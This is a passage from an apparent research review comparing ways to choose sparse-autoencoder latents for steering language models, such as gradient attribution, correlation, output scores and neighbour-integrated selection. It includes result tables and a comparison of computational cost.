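For very small steering steps, the attribution had the right sign for all 380 latents the researchers tested, while regression coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. A gradient predicts small steps almost by definition, so this mainly confirms that the researchers calculated the attribution correctly. Larger steps are more informative. When the researchers added each latent's maximum observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for 93% to 98% of latents, depending on the model and how they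 had chosen the latents, compared with 50% to 83% for regression coefficients. With steps five times as large, the attribution was wrong by more than half of its own value for 39% to 74% of latents.

In experiments that switched off one latent at a time, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. Much of this difference comes from the setup, because the regression used only the last token while the ablation changed nearly all tokens. As a result, about a third of the latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models rarely or never affected the regression's prediction, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Averaging over tokens almost removed that problem, but the regression's sign still differed from the attribution's for 16% to 54% of latents.

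Guo and colleagues then compared six ways to choose up to ten latents per task. They tested each chosen set by switching it off on new prompts. The table shows how much larger the effect was for sets chosen by attribution, in standard deviations of the log-probability, across 28 combinations of model and task.

| Score used for the other set | What it measures | Attribution's lead | Combinations where attribution led |
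|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Linear relationship between average activation and output | 0.95 | 28 |
| Rank test | Whether activations tend to be higher in the top or bottom third of outputs | 0.93 | 28 |
| Difference in means | Difference in average activation between those thirds | 0.72 | 24 |
| Regression coefficient | Slope of the output on the latent's direction at the last token | 1.06 | 28 |
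| FDFI | Importance for prediction, allowing for correlated latents | 0.49 | 23 |

FDFI's lead is uncertain, since its interval runs from −0.18 to 1.44. The other comparisons are strong evidence that the ten latents with the highest correlations are not the ten with the largest effects. But the test favours attribution in one respect, because the attribution rule chose sets to maximise total effect and so avoided latents that cancel each other. A set chosen by absolute correlation can contain five latents that raise the answer's probability and five that lower it.

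One prompt shows how far the scores can disagree. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to do better.

None of these experiments tests a shortlist of several hundred latents, which could include the latents with the largest effects even if they rank below the top ten. The closest evidence comes from steering with latents that FDFI had already selected. With small steering steps, attribution identified the latent with the largest effect in all 28 combinations of model and task, compared with about three expected by chance. When the researchers added the maximum activation, attribution was correct in 16 combinations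 and FDFI's own ranking in three. At five times the maximum activation, attribution was correct in only five. So attribution can re-rank a shortlist well, but the effects of strong steering still have to be measured directly.

### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain part of the mismatch by distinguishing input features from output features. They use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most promotes. A latent's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list.

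The output score measures the effect of strongly amplifying the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is the increase in $(1-r/V)\,p$, where $r$ is the rank and $p$ the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

A latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and moderate amplification produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

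In random samples from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features dominated the first half of the layers, and output features dominated the last third. A correlation measured on the prompt can therefore favour latents that recognise harmful requests over latents that produce refusals. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures but may still matter by passing information to later layers, so a low output score is a poor reason to discard a latent when the goal is to explain a behaviour.

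On AxBench, a steering benchmark with scores from 0 to 2, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with lower scores from an earlier study instead of their own unfiltered ones. The filter also drops any concept whose latent fails the threshold, so the higher average doesn't mean those concepts became easier to steer. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

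### Interpretability and steering

Many researchers choose latents by their descriptions, so it matters whether interpretable latents also steer well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well another model could predict which texts activate a latent from the latent's description. Their steering score combined whether the concept appeared in the output, how fluent the output was and how well it followed the instruction.

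Kendall's rank correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that strongly changed the probability of the most likely next token when amplified, and the correlation fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. This is evidence against choosing an autoencoder for steering by its interpretability score. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because each autoencoder counted as one data point.

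Steering also worked better with latents chosen by Wang and colleagues' selection rule than with those chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score, by 13% to 41% depending on the model. The paper's figure of 52.52% is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over no selection. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the best, so selection bias may explain some of the gain.

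### Adding similar latents

When an autoencoder splits a concept, some of the resulting latents can have useful directions but low scores. Liu and colleagues, who compared mutual information with differences in means, tried to recover these latents through neighbour-integrated feature selection. Their method starts with a pool of high-scoring latents larger than the final list. It goes down the ranking and adds each latent with its neighbours, the latents in the pool with the most similar directions, until the list is full. When steering, it multiplies each neighbour's strength by its similarity to the nearest core latent.

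The method raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models (Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B), four scoring rules and three tasks. The median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, but two gains in making text less toxic exceeded four points. On Gemma 3 12B, the method improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons. Filling the list with random latents from the pool worked worse than the original ranking, so similarity seems to matter.

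However, some of the neighbours look irrelevant. For example, the method added a latent for punctuation marks as a neighbour of one for medical test results, which itself has no obvious connection with toxicity. The method also can't add a latent that scored too low in the first ranking to enter the pool.

### Correlation first or effects first

The usual argument for starting with correlation is cost. The table compares the number of model runs for 425,984 latents and 4,000 prompts.

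| Method | Model runs | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 4,000 forward | Any behaviour score |
| Attribution | 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward | Outputs that vary smoothly with the activations |
| Output score or change in token probability | About 426,000 forward, on short prompts | Effects on the next token |
| Switching off every latent on every prompt | About 1.7 billion forward | Any behaviour score |
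| Correlation, then switching off 482 latents on 200 new prompts | About 100,600 forward | Any behaviour score |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution takes about three times as much as correlation. For steering, the researcher can average the gradients over prompts and multiply the average by each latent's direction, which takes about a billion multiplications for all latents. Guo and colleagues needed at most about two hours on GPUs for each model and analysis. Saving computation is therefore a good reason not to try every latent separately, but a weak reason to prefer correlation to attribution.

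The better argument for correlation is that it works with scores that have no gradient, such as human ratings. The researcher could replace the ratings with the log-probability of a typical flattering reply, which has a gradient, but latents that affect this reply may not affect flattery in general. Correlation also reflects how active latents are on the prompts, and when the aim is to detect a behaviour, the latents only need to predict it.

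If the aim is to change a behaviour and a suitable output exists, the evidence favours ranking latents by effect from the start. Adding some candidates chosen by correlation can help catch latents whose gradients are misleadingly small, such as those acting through saturated attention. Whichever ranking comes first, the final test should use new prompts and the full intervention the researcher plans. CorrSteer's pruned rule includes a small version of this test, steering with each selected latent on validation prompts.

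A large effect alone doesn't show that a latent is specific to the behaviour, because switching off a latent that the model needs for fluent text would also change refusals. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a protocol that selects a candidate latent by association, then validates it on held-out data with matched controls. The researchers intervene only after this validation. They remove the latent to see whether a particular prediction depends on it, and write to it to see whether the prediction moves as expected. For refusal, the controls could be harmless prompts of the same length, and the intervention should leave the answers to them intact.
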